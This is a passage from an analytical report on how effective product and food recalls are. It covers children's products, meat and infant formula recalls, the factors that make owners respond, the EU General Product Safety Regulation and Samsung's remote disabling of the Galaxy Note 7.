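More recent figures come from Kids In Danger's *Recall Reality* (2024). The group filed freedom-of-information requests with CPSC for firms' progress reports on 96 recalls of children's products from 2022. In the recalls with usable reports, firms had corrected an average of 22% of the units in buyers' hands.

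Only 34 of the 94 requests that had received an answer (36%) produced a usable report, meaning one with at least nine months of data and no obvious errors. Of the other reports, 31 covered less than nine months, 23 were full of redactions, four contained wrong figures and two contained no data.

The 22% is not necessarily an improvement on the 6% that CPSC reported in 2017, because the two figures cover different products. Kids In Danger looked only at children's products, including pyjamas and other goods that often break specific safety rules. CPSC looked at household goods of all kinds but excluded recalls for breaking such rules.

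The averages also seem to be calculated differently. Kids In Danger appears to have used an unweighted average, so a few small recalls could change it considerably. One firm in its study recalled just 84 baby mirrors, and the rates for individual recalls ranged from 100% for a brand of baby bottle to 0% for a finger skateboard ramp.

The missing reports are an even bigger problem, because the recalls with redacted reports averaged 4.7 times as many units as those with usable ones. They included 4moms' recall of 2.22 million MamaRoo baby rockers. If very large recalls tend to get a weaker response, as seems to have happened with cribs and strollers, the true rate for 2022 was lower than 22%. Kids In Danger blames the redactions on Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, which requires CPSC to consult the manufacturer before releasing this kind of information.

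Kids In Danger suspects the companies are hiding poor results, but nobody can confirm this without the data. The group warns that the apparent improvement over earlier years may only reflect which firms sent in complete reports. An earlier study by the group found that owners returned or repaired 10% of recalled children's products, according to FindLaw.

The overall rates are another reason for doubt. If recalls had improved across the board since CPSC's analysis, the rate for all levels should have risen too. But Kids In Danger's report gives an overall rate of 46% in one place and 43% in another, both well below CPSC's 65%.

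CPSC now publishes firms' reports on its *Monthly Progress Reports* page, which offers a data file for recalls since August 2022 but no summary rate. Kids In Danger examined the agency's data in 2024 and found 58 products from 2022, eight of which had no figures. It also could not tell whether an entry covered one month or 18, which makes it hard to calculate a fair average.

For 2025, CPSC reported 542 recalls and safety warnings, covering roughly 26 million products, and more than 88,250 notices asking online marketplaces to remove listings. These figures don't show how many products owners returned or fixed.

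### Deaths after the Rock 'n Play recall

In three of the 865 cases in CPSC's 2017 data, people died after the firm had announced the recall. A later and better-known example is Fisher-Price's Rock 'n Play, an inclined sleeper for babies. The company recalled all 4.7 million sleepers on 12 April 2019, after babies had died when they rolled onto their stomach or side while unrestrained, or in other circumstances. Owners could get a refund. In January 2023, the company and the agency announced the recall again because at least eight more babies had died, according to CPSC's *Fisher-Price Reannounces Recall of 4.7 Million Rock ‘n Play Sleepers* (2023).

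Motherly's *Parents warned once again not to use Fisher Price Rock ‘n Play* quotes a CPSC statement that gives a total of about 100 reported deaths, with more than 30 reported by the time of the recall and about 70 since. Most of those 70 apparently happened before the recall, and at least eight deaths are known to have happened after it. Fisher-Price said it had been unable to confirm some details in the reports.

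The same thing happened with a similar product, the Kids2 Rocking Sleeper. Fifteen babies died in it, four of them after its recall, according to a statement by the then chair of the CPSC (Hoehn-Saric, 2023).

In *Eight New Deaths in Rock ‘n Play as Tragedies Mount* (2023), one CPSC commissioner blamed the way Fisher-Price had run its recall, saying that the incentives were too weak to attract enough owners and the process had too many hurdles. Resale added to the problem. Selling a recalled product is illegal in the United States, but CPSC staff had to send 3,981 requests to remove listings for the sleepers between February 2022 and March 2023, or about ten a day. *Chair Hoehn-Saric Letter to Mattel CEO Ynon Kreiz* (Hoehn-Saric, 2023) gives these figures and urges the company to do more.

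These listings complicate the argument for counting only products still in use. A family whose baby has outgrown a sleeper may put it in the attic, where it is harmless. CPSC's method for cribs and strollers would treat many such products as gone. But if the family sells the sleeper years later, another baby will sleep in it, and the new owner may never have heard of the recall.

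## How much recalled food is recovered?

Meat and poultry companies in the United States usually recover less than a third of what they recall. *Twenty-two years of U.S. meat and poultry product recalls* (2016) covers 1,515 recalls from 1994 to 2015 and gives the amount recovered for 944 of them. Companies recovered nothing in 110 of the 944. The median recovery rate in the others was 29%, so companies recovered less than 29% in more than half of the 944 recalls.

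Like many household goods, most food is cheap, and shops often have no record of who bought it. But people also eat food, often before anyone knows that it is dangerous. The recovery rate therefore combines two shares:

recovery rate = share of the food left when the recall starts × share of that remainder recovered

The recovery rate depends on the share of the food that is left when the recall begins and the share of that food the company recovers. Only the second share depends on how well the company runs the recall. If people have already eaten 70% of a batch, the recovery rate can't exceed 30%. FSIS publishes the quantity recovered but not the quantity that was left, so a rate of 20% could mean that the company recovered all the remaining food or that it missed most of it.

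### E. coli recalls from 2000 to 2012

*Factors associated with recovery of meat products following recalls* (Seys, Sampedro and Hedberg, 2016) examined 172 recalls of meat, mostly beef, contaminated with Shiga toxin-producing E. coli, which can cause severe illness. The researchers took the pounds recalled and recovered from FSIS data, and production dates and distribution details from the agency's press releases.

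Companies recalled about 84 million pounds of meat and recovered about 27 million, or roughly a third. The median recovery rate was 18%, but few recalls were close to it. In more than half, the company recovered either at most 10% of the meat or at least 90%. One likely explanation is that some recalls start while the meat is still in a few warehouses, and others start after most of it has reached kitchens.

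Seys and colleagues compared groups of recalls using the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks all the recalls by recovery rate and checks whether one group tends to rank higher than the other. Recovery was higher when the meat had gone only to hotels, restaurants and institutions, and lower when it had gone only to shops. It was also higher when the company had supplied one or two states than when it had supplied the whole country. The researchers suggest that meat is quicker to trace when its distribution is simpler.

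Companies recovered a smaller share of the meat when it was older and when the recall was larger. Both findings come from dividing the recalls at the median, once by age and once by size, and using a chi-squared test to check whether low recovery was more common in one half than chance would explain. The association was stronger for age (chi-squared = 27.9) than for size (15.2). Recovery did not differ significantly between fresh and frozen meat, although frozen meat keeps for much longer.

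The researchers tested these factors one at a time, so the results don't show how much each one matters on its own. For example, national recalls tended to be larger. The data also have errors. In nine recalls, companies reported recovering more meat than they had recalled, perhaps because they mixed in other products. The researchers counted these recalls as 100% recovered.

The results may not apply to other contaminated meat either. *Assessment of Meat and Poultry Product Recalls Due to Salmonella Contamination* (2017) covered the same years and found that recovery did not depend on distribution, the age of the product or the size of the recall.

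### Recalls that follow illness

Both studies found that companies recovered a smaller share when people had already fallen ill. Most of the other recalls for contamination began with a positive test at the plant, often before the meat had travelled far. A recall prompted by illness starts much later, because someone has to eat the meat, fall ill and get a diagnosis. Investigators then have to link several patients to the same food and trace it to a plant, while other people go on eating the meat.

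An earlier USA Today analysis found a similar pattern. The average recovery rate was 44% for 73 meat recalls in 2006 and 2007, but 20% for the five that followed reports of illness, according to The Beef Site's *Most Recalled Meat is Eaten* (2007). Five recalls are too few for a reliable average. Small and large recalls also count equally in the 44% average, so it isn't comparable with the one-third of all pounds that companies recovered in the E. coli recalls.

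In 2013, FSIS began requiring plants to keep control of meat that it tests for E. coli and other adulterants until the results arrive. This prevents some of the recalls in which companies would have recovered the most meat, and Seys and colleagues expected illness to prompt a larger share of the remaining recalls. The average recovery rate may therefore have fallen since then, even if less contaminated meat reaches the public.

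Recent figures can't confirm this. Food Safety Magazine's *Foreign Material, Undeclared Allergens Caused Most USDA Food Recalls in 2025* (2026) summarises FSIS data on 42 recalls covering 71.4 million pounds, but does not include the amount recovered.

The averages also leave out many of the worst cases, because a product has no recovery rate when FSIS issues a public health alert instead of requesting a recall. The agency issued 24 of these alerts in 2025, up from an average of about four a year before the pandemic, according to Food Poisoning Bulletin (2026).

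Even a recall with a low recovery rate can prevent illness. The Salmonella study estimated that recalls prompted by illness prevented 19,000 further cases between 2003 and 2012. It multiplied the number of illnesses per pound eaten by the number of pounds recovered. This assumes that the recovered meat was as dangerous as the meat people ate. If so, each pound recovered prevents about the same amount of harm, however much remains uncollected.

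### The Pilgrim's Pride audit

In 2002, the poultry company Pilgrim's Pride recalled 27.4 million pounds of deli meat that might have contained Listeria, a bacterium that can kill vulnerable people. It recovered just over 5.5 million pounds, or about 20%. FSIS still judged the recall effective and closed it several months later.

The Agriculture Department's inspector general examined 582 forms on which FSIS staff had recorded their effectiveness checks and found discrepancies in 389 (67%). Just Food reported that the auditors blamed a "careless approach" by the agency's compliance officers and supervisors. The inspector general later reported in *Oversight of the Recall by Hallmark/Westland Meat Packaging Company* (2009) that FSIS also had no process for choosing which customers to check.

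FSIS responded by introducing a sampling method based on health risk, but had trouble applying it to an even larger recall. In 2008, Hallmark recalled more than 143 million pounds of beef, covering two years of production, because it had slaughtered cattle that could not stand. The company recovered 51.7 million pounds, or 36%.

FSIS contacted 203 businesses from a list of 9,502 that might have received the beef. The inspector general found that 83 of these checks were useless, because 66 of the businesses had not bought the beef, 12 did not trade in meat and five had closed. None of the 203 still had recalled beef on sale, and FSIS again declared success.

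The other 120 businesses were not a random sample. The list contained 480 duplicates, and staff had replaced some unsuitable businesses with the next name on it. The inspector general concluded that the agency's finding was not statistically supportable. If the sample had been random, finding none of the 120 still offering the recalled beef would have been fairly good evidence that it was off the market. It would have implied, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 2.5% of recipients still offered it. Even a perfect sample could not have shown what happened to the 91 million pounds that Hallmark never recovered.

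### The ByHeart formula recall

Shops can also keep selling food after a recall. On 8 November 2025, ByHeart recalled some of its infant formula because of a link to botulism, a rare illness that can paralyse babies. Three days later, it extended the recall to all its formula. By mid-December, the outbreak had sickened 51 babies in 19 states, according to Food Safety News (2025).

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates most food other than meat and poultry, worked with state and local officials to check shops more than 4,000 times. They found recalled formula in over 175 locations across 36 states, or roughly one location for every 23 checks. The share of all shops could be higher or lower, because officials may have visited some more than once or chosen those they suspected. Under FSIS's test for meat recalls that follow illness, one in 200 would be too many.

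The FDA said that one shop still had the formula on sale more than three weeks after the recall. It also said it had received no reports of formula on shelves since 26 November, only 18 days after the recall began. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the agency learned of the late case another way or miscounted.

In December, the FDA sent warning letters to Target, Walmart, Kroger and Albertsons. Some shop staff had not heard about the recall, while others were unsure which batches it covered, though it covered all of them. Some shops stocked new deliveries after the recall notice or restocked cans that customers had returned. Inspectors found a Target shop in Arkansas offering $2 off the recalled formula.

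All four companies could have removed the product without tracing any buyers. The FDA has since widened its warnings. In July 2026, during a second botulism outbreak linked to formula, it wrote to the whole infant formula supply chain about monitoring and production (Beach, 2026, *FDA letter reinforces responsibilities of infant formula supply chain*).

### What people do at home

Once recalled food is in people's homes, the recall depends on them checking for it. Hallman, Cuite and Hooker (2009), in *Consumer responses to food recalls*, surveyed 1,101 Americans by telephone in 2008. According to the U.S. National Library of Medicine, 84% said they paid close attention to news of food recalls and 81% said they told other people about them. But Progressive Grocer reported that only about 60% had ever looked for recalled food at home, and 10% had ever found any.

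The gap between what people say and do may be even larger, because the 60% is also self-reported. Someone who looked once in ten years counts the same as someone who looks every time. Many respondents also thought they were less likely than other people to have bought recalled food. About 12% said they had eaten food they believed was under recall.

Other people overreact, and more than 25% had simply thrown food away after hearing about a recall. Some of that food was probably safe. The rest may not count as recovered, just as a recalled toy its owner throws away still counts as uncorrected.

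Low awareness is partly due to the number of recalls. In a survey for FSIS's *In-Home Food Safety Behaviors and Consumer Education* (2021), about 78% of respondents remembered hearing of ten or fewer recalls over roughly six months in 2019, when there were around 200. Few people would have bought more than a handful of the recalled products, so they only needed to hear about the ones they had at home.

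A small survey suggests that people are more willing to change their shopping than to deal with food they already have. In *Improving Food and Medication Recall Notifications to Enhance Consumer Safety*, Gualtieri, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found that 42 of 118 respondents (36%) had taken direct action over a recall that affected them, while 88 of 117 (75%) had changed what they bought or consumed. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and its 120 online respondents may not be typical.

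### Alerts through loyalty cards

Loyalty cards link purchases to customers, so shops can phone, text or email some of the buyers that a public announcement misses. *Your loyalty cards could save your life*, a 2026 opinion piece in Food Safety News, says that food companies in the United States have no legal duty to notify consumers directly. Its author, Roger Hancock, runs a company that sells recall software. He acknowledges that alerts reach only customers who have joined a loyalty scheme, but gives no figures on how much food the alerts help to recover. Most respondents in the survey by Gualtieri and colleagues supported alerts based on data from loyalty cards, credit cards or health insurance.

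A British recall in December 2017 gives some idea of how well direct notice works. A retailer recalled frozen burgers after a national E. coli outbreak and contacted 57,000 customers who had bought them. About 19,000 of the 30,252 units, or 63%, were destroyed, according to *Investigation into a national outbreak of STEC O157:H7*.

The 63% recovery rate is well above the rates in most US meat recalls, but the retailer's messages to customers may not be the main reason. The burgers had a shelf life of at least a year, so many were probably still in freezers, and the 63% may include unsold stock. The retailer also contacted more customers than there were recalled units, so either some customers had bought other batches or each unit contained several packs.

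A company with purchase records can refund customers more easily than it can get the food back. CBS News' *Organic formula brand issues recall after 3 babies diagnosed with infant botulism* (2026) reported that when Nara recalled its organic infant formula in June 2026, it automatically refunded recent online buyers, while Target customers had to return the formula or apply for a refund. An automatic refund shows that the company knows who the buyer is, but it isn't evidence that the buyer threw the formula away.

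### How delay limits recovery

A short delay can reduce the amount of food recovered by more than a well-run recall can make up for. If people eat half of the remaining supply each week, and the company always recovers 80% of whatever is left when the recall starts, then starting a week late cuts recovery from 80% to 40% of the original supply. Even a perfect recall would recover only 50% by then.

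| Start of recall | Food left | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 week | 50% | 40% |
| After 2 weeks | 25% | 20% |
| After 4 weeks | 6% | 5% |

The company does equally well each time, but its recovery rate falls from 40% to 5%. Recovering every remaining pound in the fourth week would raise the rate only to 6%.

Real delays can be far longer. In a Listeria outbreak linked to ready-made pasta, the first person fell ill in August 2024, but the first recall came in June 2025, according to U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Food for Thought 2026* (2026). Companies recalled 15 more types of pasta from September onwards. Some illnesses in the ByHeart outbreak dated back to December 2023, almost two years before the recall.

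By then, families had presumably used up most of the formula from the earliest batches, so no recall could have recovered it. Recovery rates for food are therefore low partly because some of the food no longer exists. Products such as cots and computer files are not used up, so the same low rate would leave much more of the hazard in circulation.

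## What makes owners respond to a recall?

Before a maker can count a product as remedied, the recall message has to reach the owner, who must then notice it, recognise the product as theirs, decide that the remedy is worth the trouble and complete it. Some owners drop out at each step, so the completion rate can be low even when most steps go fairly well.

In an invented example, a firm's recall reaches 30% of owners. Of these, 70% notice the message, and 80% of those who notice it recognise the product. Half of the people who recognise it decide to act and complete the remedy, which combines the last two steps. The response rate is:

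0.30 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 8.4%

The table shows what happens if the firm improves one part of the recall or several.

| Change to the invented recall | Response rate |
|---|---|
| None | 8.4% |
| Reach rises from 30% to 95% | 26.6% |
| Reach rises from 30% to 100% | 28.0% |
| Decision and completion rise from 50% to 95% | 16.0% |
| Both rise to 95% | 50.5% |

Reaching 95% of owners more than triples the response, but almost three-quarters of owners still don't get the product fixed. Even if the firm reached every owner, the rate couldn't exceed 28% unless the other steps also improved. A 90% rate would require about 97% success at each of the four stages. CPSC's recall alerts show a similar limit in practice, with a consumer-level rate of only about 50%.

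Each percentage in the formula covers only the owners who got through the previous step, and changing one can change the others. Owners whom the firm finds only after a long search may care less about the product. But a personal letter may both reach more people than an advert and persuade more of them.

*Insights into product recall effectiveness* (2020), by BEIS, then the UK's business department, uses a similar chain from a 2003 review for the US government. BEIS doubts that most owners consciously weigh the pros and cons of taking part. People often rely on rules of thumb, and earlier research on safety warnings found that even a minor inconvenience makes them much less likely to comply.

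### Five factors in vehicle recalls

In GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2024), the auditors identified five main influences on whether owners get a recalled vehicle repaired:

- convenience
- how dangerous the owner thinks the defect is
- whether the owner knows about the recall
- the availability of parts
- the age of the vehicle

The first two affect the owner's decision, while a lack of parts prevents the repair. Age affects both whether the recall reaches the owner and whether the owner acts on it.

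GAO reviewed ten years of literature and interviewed NHTSA officials and 27 organisations, including eight manufacturers. Its list of factors is a good guide to earlier findings and industry beliefs, but it doesn't estimate how much each factor changes the completion rate. For example, 14 of the 27 organisations said that owners consider how long the repair will take and how far away the dealer is. Their agreement makes the claim plausible but doesn't measure what owners do.

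NHTSA had found similar barriers in 2019, in focus groups with 189 people. Some participants also worried that the dealer would try to sell them extra work, or wrongly thought that they would have to pay for the repair. This mistaken belief was a particular barrier for Hispanic owners. A manufacturer told GAO that its completion rates were lower among Hispanic owners, and suggested language problems at dealerships and fears about immigration status as reasons.

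The best evidence on convenience in GAO's review comes from repairs that require little effort from the owner. NHTSA officials said that recalls have very high completion rates when an over-the-air software update can fix the fault. One manufacturer said that mobile mechanics did 31% of its monthly repairs, though some of those owners would presumably have gone to a dealer otherwise.

GAO recommended that NHTSA plan regular research into why owners respond, and that it do more to record the lessons from work with outside organisations. NHTSA agreed, but GAO still listed both recommendations as open as of its last update in January 2026. NHTSA then expected to publish some initial research later that year. A move to a new computer system had delayed its work on lessons learned.

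### Testing direct notice

An experiment can separate the effect of direct notice from differences between firms and products by showing different notices to otherwise similar people. The European Commission's *Behavioural study on strategies to improve the effectiveness of product recalls* (2021) did this in an online experiment with 10,013 people in ten countries.

Participants imagined owning a product, such as a washing machine, toy or car, and answered questions about it. Meanwhile, either an email alert or a general banner advert about a recall appeared on screen. Those who clicked on it saw the full notice, written either as a personal email or as a general announcement, and chose whether to go on.

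| | Direct notice | General notice |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the first alert | 25% | 17% |
| Went on after the full notice, among those who clicked | 72% | 31% |
| Completed both steps | 18% | 5% |

The last row is the product of the first two, assuming that each person saw the same kind of notice at both stages. Under that assumption, direct notice produced more than three times the response.

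Most of the difference came after people had clicked, so a personal message did more than attract attention. The study's focus groups suggest that it can also help owners recognise the recalled product as their own. A German participant said that a personal message would make them assume the recall was about their own coffee maker, while a general notice seemed to be about one that only looked like it.

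The experiment recorded what people did in a simulation, where nobody was in danger or stood to get a refund, so the 18% isn't a forecast for real recalls. The difference between the two kinds of notice is more informative, and the second-stage result held for every country and product tested. Still, three-quarters of the people who saw the direct alert did not click on it.

Outside an experiment, many firms can't contact every buyer personally. When the British pharmacy chain Boots recalled a product in 2002 and 2003, it identified 43% of the buyers through its loyalty card scheme and sent them letters in envelopes marked with a red warning. To reach the rest, it relied on notices in its shops and on its website, and some shop managers arranged for notices in local doctors' surgeries.

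The sender of a recall letter may also matter. Four of the eight manufacturers that GAO interviewed thought owners paid more attention to a letter from a third party, such as a state motor vehicle department, than to one from the manufacturer. One company said that letters from these departments had increased its completion rates by 150% to 350%.

The upper figure, an increase of 350%, can't describe a typical recall, because a rate can become 4.5 times as high only if it starts at 22% or less. The company may have been describing the pace of repairs after the letters went out, or a group of owners who had rarely responded before. Another manufacturer gave a range of 5% to 40% for its joint efforts. Both companies supplied their own figures, and GAO did not report a comparison with similar owners who received no such letter.

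### Does the wording matter?

BEIS tested changes to the recall notice in an online trial with 3,024 people from a UK panel. Each person read one of four notices for a washer-dryer that might catch fire. One was a standard notice. The others added a picture of the danger, set out the next steps more clearly, or told readers that the recall probably affected them.

The researchers then recorded whether people asked for a link to more information about recalls, clicked on it, and spent time on the page. About 39% to 44% asked for the link, and 72% to 80% of those clicked on it. None of the three measures differed significantly between the notices. However, these measures only loosely indicate whether an owner would arrange a repair, because an owner could book one without wanting to read about recalls in general.

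In the trial, people who read the clearer list of steps said they would respond sooner than those who read the standard notice. This was the only difference in what people said they would do. Those who read the clearer steps were no more likely to say they would respond at all, but most people in every group chose the highest likelihood, so an improvement would have been hard to detect. The picture made people more distressed but did not increase their intention to act.

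BEIS also tested the word "voluntary", which firms often use when no regulator has ordered the recall. Owners might take it to mean they can safely ignore the notice. Australian focus groups had reported this misunderstanding, and some participants in the Commission's groups also found the word weak or confusing.

In the BEIS trial, people read a short notice about an electric heater, either with or without the word "voluntary". Those who saw the word thought it was slightly less dangerous to keep using the heater, by between 0.04 and 0.18 points on a five-point scale. Both groups were about equally likely to think they had to send the heater back or dispose of it.

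BEIS recommended leaving the word out. The advice is sensible even though the effect was small, because following it adds no expense. It would also change many notices. The Commission's researchers examined 55 recall campaigns and found that 35 used language that could make the risk seem smaller, including 27 whose notices described the recall or replacement programme as voluntary or precautionary.

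The Commission's focus groups showed other ways a notice can fail. One Portuguese participant would have made another coffee or two after a warning that a coffee machine might "overheat", but would never have switched it on again after a stronger warning. A red border caught some people's attention but reminded others of spam. Photographs helped people recognise a product, but one participant pointed out that the owner of a black machine might see a picture of a white one and think theirs wasn't affected. Focus groups are useful for finding such problems, but they can't show how many owners each one affects.

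### Repair kits, refunds and reputation

The remedy can also affect whether owners act. Raithel, Hock and Mafael (2023) studied this in *Product recall effectiveness and consumers’ participation in corrective actions*, using data from real recalls and two experiments. They used freedom-of-information law to request the response figures for 338 CPSC recalls from 2001 to 2013. They received figures for 217, and the firms claimed confidentiality for the other 121.

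The researchers calculated the consumer-level rate for each recall. They counted a remedy as full if the firm took responsibility for a free repair, replacement or refund, and as partial if the owner had to do some of the work, such as fitting a repair kit. They measured each firm's reputation with *Fortune* magazine's survey of executives, directors and analysts.

The researchers then used a form of regression suited to percentages to estimate each factor's effect while holding the others constant. They also tried to correct for selection, because firms chose which remedy to offer and could refuse to release their data. The table gives some of the results. Where no comparison is stated, the effect is for an increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how much a factor typically varies between recalls.

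| Factor | Change in consumer-level rate | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|
| Full remedy, compared with partial | +11.4 points | Yes |
| Higher price | +12.3 points | Yes |
| Longer time on sale | −11.1 points | Yes |
| More units recalled | −4.0 points | Yes |
| More news coverage | −3.1 points | Yes |
| High hazard, compared with low | −5.9 points | No |
| More reported incidents, relative to units recalled | −0.7 points | No |
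| Owners more often register this type of product | −2.0 points | No |

An increase of 11.4 percentage points is large given how few owners respond to a typical household recall. But only about 26 of the recalls (12%) had a partial remedy, so the comparison depends on a small group.

The benefit of a full remedy also depended on the firm's reputation. Adding the study's average effects gives an increase of roughly 24 points for a firm one standard deviation above the average reputation, and almost no change for a firm one standard deviation below. Raithel and colleagues suggest that people who trust a brand see a repair kit as a sign that the fault is minor and a full remedy as a sign that it is serious.

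They also report that firms with better reputations had lower response rates, all else equal, but in their model this applies to partial remedies. The coefficient for reputation is −0.390, and a full remedy adds 0.371, which nearly cancels the effect. A well-regarded firm that offers a full remedy therefore has little reason to expect a lower response rate.

The negative result for news coverage doesn't mean that publicity puts owners off. The measure counts Associated Press articles on the day of the announcement, and journalists may pay most attention to recalls that are difficult for other reasons. The registration result is also weak, because the researchers asked 581 people whether they had ever registered a product of each type, which doesn't show how many buyers in a particular recall had registered theirs.

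Two experiments tested the explanations more directly. In one, 370 people read about a fictitious recall of their own brand of laptop over a battery that could overheat. The firm offered either a repair kit or a free inspection and full repair. People rated how likely they were to take part on a seven-point scale, averaging 5.24 for the full repair and 4.90 for the kit. The difference was small (0.18 standard deviations) and not significant at the researchers' 5% threshold (p = 0.078).

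People offered the full repair felt more confident that they could comply with the recall, and this confidence accounted for part of the difference. The effect was stronger for brands they admired.

The other experiment described a smartphone battery that could burn the user's skin. Some of the 371 participants read that there had been no reports of burns, while others read that there had been 372. The average likelihood of taking part in the recall was 4.74 in the first group and 5.05 in the second, again not a significant difference (p = 0.101). This fits the data from real recalls, in which the number of reported incidents had no clear effect on its own.

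### What people say they would do

Both experiments measured intentions, which are a poor guide to how many people will act. In the Commission's survey, 85% of people who imagined a recall said they would contact the company. Among the 1,147 who had experienced a recall of something they owned, only 50% said they had done so. Another 13% had disposed of the product, 24% had kept using it with extra caution, and 13% had done nothing.

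Even the 50% is probably too high for all owners, because it leaves out anyone who never heard about the recall. The figure also relies on people's memories and honesty. In the BEIS trial, 95% of those who remembered a recall of a large household appliance said they had complied, whereas BEIS put the usual response rate at 10% to 20%. BEIS suggested that people who join an online panel and complete a survey on recalls may also be more interested in recalls than other owners.

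Stated intentions can still help compare two notices if both groups exaggerate to a similar extent. They are less useful when nearly everyone says they would respond, as in the BEIS trial.

The Commission also asked 153 people why they had taken no action in a real recall. 25% said that the product was cheap, 21% that the process took too much time or effort, and 20% that they saw no risk in continuing to use it. People could give more than one reason. For cheap goods, a little effort may be enough to put people off. In one Spanish recall, owners had to take a €15 folding beach chair back to the shop.

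### The EU's General Product Safety Regulation

EU law now requires firms to do some of what this research recommends. The General Product Safety Directive had no specific rules on how to run a recall or what remedy to offer. The General Product Safety Regulation, which replaced it on 13 December 2024, requires firms to directly notify all affected consumers they can identify, without undue delay. If they can't contact everyone, they must also publish a recall notice through other channels.

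The recall notice must avoid terms that make the risk seem smaller, including "voluntary" and "precautionary". Firms must normally let consumers choose between at least two of repair, replacement and refund, at no cost. They can offer just one if the others would be impossible or disproportionate. Firms can leave a repair to owners only if owners can do it easily and safely.

These duties cover several steps in the chain, but a firm can notify customers directly only if it knows who they are. The rule on wording has weaker support than the others because the word "voluntary" made little difference in the BEIS trial. A fair test of the regulation would compare consumer-level rates for similar products before and after December 2024. Comparing the number of recalls or notices would not show whether more owners responded.

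### Which factors have the strongest evidence?

The table ranks the factors by the strength of the evidence that they affect how owners respond. A factor can rank low because researchers have tested it and found little effect, or because nobody has tested it well.

| Rank | Factor | Main evidence | Correlation alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct notice | Behaviour in a simulated recall, supported by real recalls | No |
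| 2 | Full remedy | Data from 217 recalls, and an inconclusive experiment on intentions | No |
| 3 | Convenience | Research on safety warnings, owners' stated reasons, and high completion of software repairs | For recalls, largely |
| 4 | Price, product age and prompt remedy | Consistent patterns in recall data | Yes |
| 5 | Letters from a trusted third party | Manufacturers' own figures | Yes |
| 6 | Firm's reputation | Recall data, and participants' ratings of brands they already owned | Yes |
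| 7 | Perceived danger | Owners say it matters, but the measured effects are weak or inconsistent | No |
| 8 | Wording of the notice | Small effects on stated intentions and perceived danger, none on recorded behaviour | No |

A product's price and age are more useful for predicting a recall's completion rate than their rank suggests, because the patterns appear in several sets of data. But these patterns are only correlations, and a firm can't change the price or age of a product it has already sold. The two experiments by Raithel and colleagues don't settle the effect of reputation, because participants chose brands they already owned, and people who own an admired brand may differ from others in ways that also affect their response.

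The low rank of perceived danger is surprising, since GAO counts it among the five main factors for vehicles. Some of the literature GAO reviewed found higher completion rates for defects that owners consider more dangerous, such as fuel system faults, than for seat faults. For household goods, the hazard ratings in recall data come from regulators or researchers, and owners may disagree with them. A firm can describe a serious risk accurately and still fail to convince someone who has used the product for years without an accident.

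## What can a maker withdraw when it controls the product remotely?

Most recalls depend on the owner, who has to hear about the recall, recognise the product and get it fixed. A maker that can send commands to the product can skip much of this by repairing it with new software or disabling it. If the product is a service, the maker can stop providing it.

In the hypothetical household recall, the firm reached 30% of owners and lost some at each later step, so the response rate was 8.4%. Suppose the same product connects to the internet and the firm can send a fix that installs itself. If 95% of units go online during the recall and the fix works on 98% of those, the firm repairs 93% of all units (0.95 × 0.98) without anyone reading a letter. If the product asks permission first and only 60% of owners agree, the rate falls to 56%.

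A maker can correct faulty software remotely with an update, but it can't replace a battery or an airbag inflator that way. When the fault is physical, the maker can only warn the owner, limit how the product works, or disable it from a distance.

### The Galaxy Note 7

Samsung tried all of these in 2016 with the Galaxy Note 7, a smartphone with a dangerous battery. The CPSC announced the US recall on 15 September, after users reported that some phones had caught fire while charging. By 27 September, Samsung had recovered 60% of the recalled phones in South Korea and the United States, according to *Samsung Says It Has 60% of Recalled Galaxy Note 7 Phones* (2016), a Reuters report carried by Fortune.

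Some of the replacement phones were faulty too, so Samsung and the CPSC extended the recall to cover them. Owners could get a refund or exchange the Note 7 for another Samsung phone. By early November, owners in the United States had returned about 85% of the phones, leaving roughly 285,000 outstanding (Salvatore F., 2016, *Samsung says about 85 percent of Note 7s have been returned*). Those two figures imply a total of about 1.9 million phones.

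Samsung then released an update that displayed a recall message whenever the owner turned on the screen and kept the battery from charging beyond 60%. On 9 December, Samsung announced that the US return rate had passed 93%. It also announced a second update, which would prevent the remaining phones from charging at all and from working as mobile devices. Samsung planned to start releasing it on 19 December and finish within 30 days.

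Samsung needed mobile networks to deliver this update to every phone, and not all the networks cooperated at first. T-Mobile planned to send it on 27 December, AT&T on 5 January and Sprint on 8 January, according to Android Authority. Verizon, the largest US network, said in December that it did not plan to send the update (Fortune, 2016).

More than 96% of recalled Galaxy Note 7 phones had been returned about five months after the recall began, according to PhoneArena's *Over 96% of recalled Galaxy Note 7 units have been returned*.

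| Date | Stage of the recall | Share returned | US phones outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 September 2016 | Exchange of the original phones | 60% (South Korea and US) | Not known |
| Early November 2016 | Refund or exchange for all Note 7s, with the charging limit about to start | About 85% (US) | 285,000 |
| 9 December 2016 | Charging limit in place, disabling update announced | Over 93% (US) | Under 133,000 |
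| Early 2017 | Disabling update on some networks | Over 96% | Under 76,000 |

The last two phone counts are calculated from the total of 1.9 million, assuming in the final row that the 96% refers to the United States. The 60% in the first row isn't directly comparable with the later rates, because it covers two countries and dates from before the recall included replacement phones.

### How much did the software add?

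The disabling update probably added little to the return rate. Samsung had already reported a rate of more than 93% before it released the update in December, and the final rate was 96%, so only about three percentage points came afterwards. PhoneArena's comparison suggests a gain of 11 points because its pre-update rate of around 85% dates from early November.

Even those three points may not all be due to the software. Samsung and the networks were still contacting owners and offering refunds and other financial incentives, so some people would have returned their phones anyway. But the announcement may have persuaded some owners to act before the update reached them.

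The charging limit and the pop-up message could have had a larger effect. The return rate rose by about eight points, or roughly 150,000 phones, between early November and 9 December. Nobody compared owners who received the update with owners who only got the refund offer, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from each. Together, the two updates can account for at most about 11 of the final 96 points, because the other 85 came before Samsung limited charging.

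Those first 85 points are far above the usual rate for household goods, partly because the phone was expensive and only weeks old, and the networks had accounts with many of the buyers. Samsung also offered a full remedy, and the danger was hard to ignore. In October, US aviation regulators banned the phone from aircraft after one exploded on a Southwest Airlines flight.

The return rate also misses part of the software update's effect. A disabled phone in a drawer counts as unreturned, but its owner can no longer charge it, and the reported fires happened during charging. To measure this effect, Samsung would have needed a second rate for phones either returned or disabled. That rate would still have left out phones that never received the update, for example because their owners kept them offline.

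Unlike a letter to the original buyer, Samsung's pop-up message also reached people who had bought the phone second-hand.

### Repairing cars over the air

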